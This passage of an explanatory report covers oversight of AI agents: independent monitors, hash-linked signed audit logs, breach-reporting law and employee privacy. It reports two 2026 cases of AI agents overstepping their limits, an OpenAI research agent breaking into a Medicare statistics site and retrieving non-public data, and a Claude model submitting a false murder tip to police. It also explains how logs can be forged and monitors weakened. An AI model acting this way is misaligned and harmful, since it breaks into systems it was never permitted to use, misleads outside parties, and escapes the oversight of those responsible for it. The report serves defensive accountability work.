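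Checks inside the agent's own program are the weakest in this respect. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that one fault can disable both the program and the check, and that the same team changes both under the same deadlines. It is safer to run the monitor under a separate account, with settings the agent's credentials can't change. The agent should be able to add entries to the log but not edit or delete them. A lack of data should also trigger an alarm, for example if the monitor has received nothing for a minute while the agent is still calling its model.

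This separation is harder when the agent's job is to maintain the monitoring software. Such an agent can work on a copy, and a person can review its changes while the existing software continues to monitor the agent. The control system may also run agents of its own. Oswal and Cadeddu subject theirs to the same checks and kill switch as their customers' agents. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the checks are correct, but it means no agent is exempt.

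### What a useful log contains

IMDA recommends recording an agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all its components. For the two fraudulent payments, an investigator would want to answer these questions:

| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Who started the task? | The employee or schedule, and the agent's own identity |
| What misled the agent? | The emails and files it read, in order |
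| Did the rules allow the payment? | The version of each rule at the time, its result and any approval |
| Had the agent itself changed? | The versions of its model, instructions, tool descriptions and other software |
| Did the money leave? | The bank's reply |

Companies could easily overlook the last three. If someone raised the payment limit from £5,000 to £10,000 in May, a record that only names the rule won't show whether an £8,000 payment in April broke it. Oswal and Cadeddu therefore save each new version of an action's definition without overwriting the old one, and every record points to the version that applied.

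Oswal and Cadeddu say that without a record of the agent's components, investigators can't tell a poor choice by the model from a manipulated tool description or compromised software. Their own log records whether the software authorised an action, but this doesn't prove that the action succeeded, so the manufacturer would also need the bank's reply.

### How linked entries reveal tampering

An ordinary log is little help in a dispute if the company that keeps it could have edited it. Linking the entries makes edits detectable. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.

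A simple formula shows the idea. Suppose each code is the last three digits of 7 × the previous code + the payment in pounds, starting from zero. The log contains payments of £140, £90 and £200, and someone later changes the £90 to £900:

| Entry | Original payment | Original code | Code recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £140 | 140 | 140 |
| 2 | £90 | 070 | 880 |
| 3 | £200 | 690 | 360 |

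An auditor who recalculates the codes gets 880 and 360, which don't match the 070 and 690 in the log. Anyone could find another payment that gives the same code under this formula, such as £1,090 instead of £90. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with the hash functions that real systems use.

A forger could still replace all the later codes with recalculated ones, so the software also signs each entry. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Oswal and Cadeddu use a different key for each customer and keep it in a separate service that signs entries without releasing the key.

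Linking and signing entries takes time, and because each entry depends on the one before, entries have to queue when many agents act at once. The software can shorten the wait by saving an entry immediately and signing it a moment later, but someone could alter the entry in between without leaving a trace. Oswal and Cadeddu consider the choice to delay signing a security decision, so a company shouldn't leave it to whoever is trying to make the system faster.

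Customers can export the records and check them with a tool that doesn't rely on the vendor's systems. But valid entries don't prove that the record is complete, since an export could contain 400 genuine entries and leave out 30 others. Oswal and Cadeddu say that an export should state which period it covers, and that the software should mark it as incomplete unless it can establish that nothing is missing. Their own system originally handled this incorrectly.

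Someone with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite even a signed log and sign it again. Anyone holding an earlier export could prove that the two versions differ, but without one the forgery might go undetected. To guard against this, the manufacturer could email the latest code to its outside auditor every evening. This would also reveal whether someone had deleted entries from the end of the log, which the remaining links can't show because they stay intact.

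A log with linked entries can still be inaccurate or incomplete. If the agent records a false reason for a payment, the log preserves it unchanged. An action that never passes through the system leaves no entry.

### How long two incidents in 2026 took to come to light

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government body, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

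| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the agency's security staff saw it | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| From the email until the prime minister's office learned of it | 10 to 19 September | Nine days |

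The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI told the agency it had no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or credentials.

Better monitoring could have shortened the first delay. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, whereas its monitor for internal coding agents once flagged an agent within 15 minutes. Monitoring could not have shortened the second delay, because OpenAI already knew about the breach. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and said it should have responded better. It has since added monitoring so that staff can stop training immediately if a model misuses the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). An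 OpenAI executive told an Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

The agency lost another day and a half because the email went to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Any company could receive a similar warning about someone else's agent, so every company should publish a security contact and have someone watch the inbox. A company that sends such a warning should also phone.

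The other incident took place on 18 July. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. A spam filter caught the tip before detectives saw it, as Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

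Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, but doesn't name the organisations involved. Anthropic says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact and that it has notified every government agency involved. In Philadelphia, though, the impact was small partly because the police had a good spam filter. Submitting a web form is such an ordinary step that a monitor might not flag it. A fixed rule that test agents may read websites but not submit forms would have prevented the tip.

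O'Flaherty (2026) writes in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that monitoring and controls were lacking in all documented cases of agents overstepping. Experts told O'Flaherty that agents inside other companies might be doing similar things unnoticed. The Medicare and Philadelphia incidents happened during AI developers' own training and testing, so they don't show how often commercial products fail in this way. But few deployers are likely to search their records as thoroughly as OpenAI did, and a deployer that hasn't found an incident may not have looked for one.

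### When a deployer has to report

A deployer's reporting duties often depend on whether personal data was involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a personal data breach includes any unauthorised disclosure of personal data, whether or not an AI system caused it. The organisation responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. A supplier that processes the data for the organisation must promptly inform it of a breach.

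If the manufacturer's delivery agent emails payroll records to a supplier, the manufacturer will probably have to notify the regulator. If the agent reveals one supplier's prices to another, the GDPR may not apply, but the contract with the first supplier may require the manufacturer to warn it. If the company assistant tells a clerk what a manager earns, the clerk has received personal data without authorisation. The manufacturer might reasonably decide not to notify the regulator if the clerk reports the mistake at once and nobody else has seen the figure, but it must still record the breach internally.

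The GDPR's 72-hour notification period starts when the company becomes aware of the breach, so it doesn't start if the company detects nothing. Poor monitoring is still a legal risk, because the GDPR separately requires appropriate security.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that use high-risk AI systems, but these don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed key obligations. According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The later date covers AI in regulated products such as machinery. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the stand-alone systems are those listed in the Act's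 Annex III.

Article 26 of the Act will require a deployer of a high-risk system to:

- follow the provider's instructions, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk
- tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents
- keep the logs the system generates automatically, as far as the deployer controls them, for at least six months
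- inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system in the workplace

The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it. It has separate duties, such as building in the automatic logging.

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't cover paying suppliers. It does cover systems that companies use to choose job applicants, decide on promotions, or monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A monitor that scores each employee's conduct could therefore be high-risk, while software that only removes card numbers from prompts probably isn't.

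A deployer can also become a provider. If the manufacturer adapted a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, it could take on the provider's duties as well. These rules can apply to a British company if it operates in the EU or if people there are subject to the system's output.

### Full logs and employees' privacy

An investigator would like a complete record of every prompt, but employees type things they would never put in a company file. Someone may ask the assistant how to word a complaint about a manager, whether a medicine causes drowsiness, or how much notice they have to give before resigning. An agent's log also includes the emails the agent read, so it contains information about people who have never used the agent.

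The GDPR allows employers to monitor staff only if they have a legal basis. Consent rarely provides one, because employees can't freely refuse. Security can be a legitimate reason if the monitoring is proportionate to the risk. The employer must tell staff what data it collects and why, collect no more than it needs, and delete the data when it is no longer necessary. A manager generally can't use a log kept for detecting leaks to judge who works hardest. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the company must assess its effects before starting.

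National rules can go further. In Germany, for example, a company with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

Banning personal use of a work system doesn't give the employer a right to read everything on it. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a sales engineer whose employer prohibited personal use of a work account, read the engineer's private messages to a fiancée and a brother on it, and dismissed the engineer. The court found that Romania had failed to protect the engineer's privacy because its courts hadn't established whether the engineer had known in advance how far the monitoring would go, or whether the employer could have used less intrusive methods. A company that tells staff only that it "may monitor AI use" might face the same questions.

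### Recording less

Companies can reduce the conflict by recording less text. For example, Oswal and Cadeddu's list of undefined actions stores parameter names but not their values. Its database table has no column for values, so a programmer can't accidentally start saving them by changing a setting. An entry might show that the agent tried to send something with a "recipient" and a "diagnosis", which is enough to decide whether to write a rule but doesn't reveal anyone's illness.

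An investigation into the false invoices would need more than names, because the fraud depended on what the emails contained. The manufacturer could therefore keep some records longer than others, for example:

| Record | Contents | Who can open it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic log | Time, agent, tool, decision, and a code in place of the employee's name | Security team | 12 months |
| Full text | Encrypted prompts, documents and tool results | Two people together, who must record their reason | 90 days |
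| Incident file | Full text of sessions connected with an alarm | Investigators | Until the case is over |

Deleting text from a linked log would normally break the chain. The software can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the log. When the company deletes the text, the hash remains and the links still work. But an employee could work out a short text, such as a salary, from its hash by hashing every plausible salary and looking for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

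How long a company should keep the full text depends on how quickly it finds problems. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify the Medicare breach, so a company with the same delay and a 30-day limit would have deleted the evidence before anyone looked for it. The 90-day limit would have been long enough for that breach, but not for the January break-in that Anthropic discovered in August. A company that usually finds problems within a week can justify deleting most of its employees' prompts much sooner.
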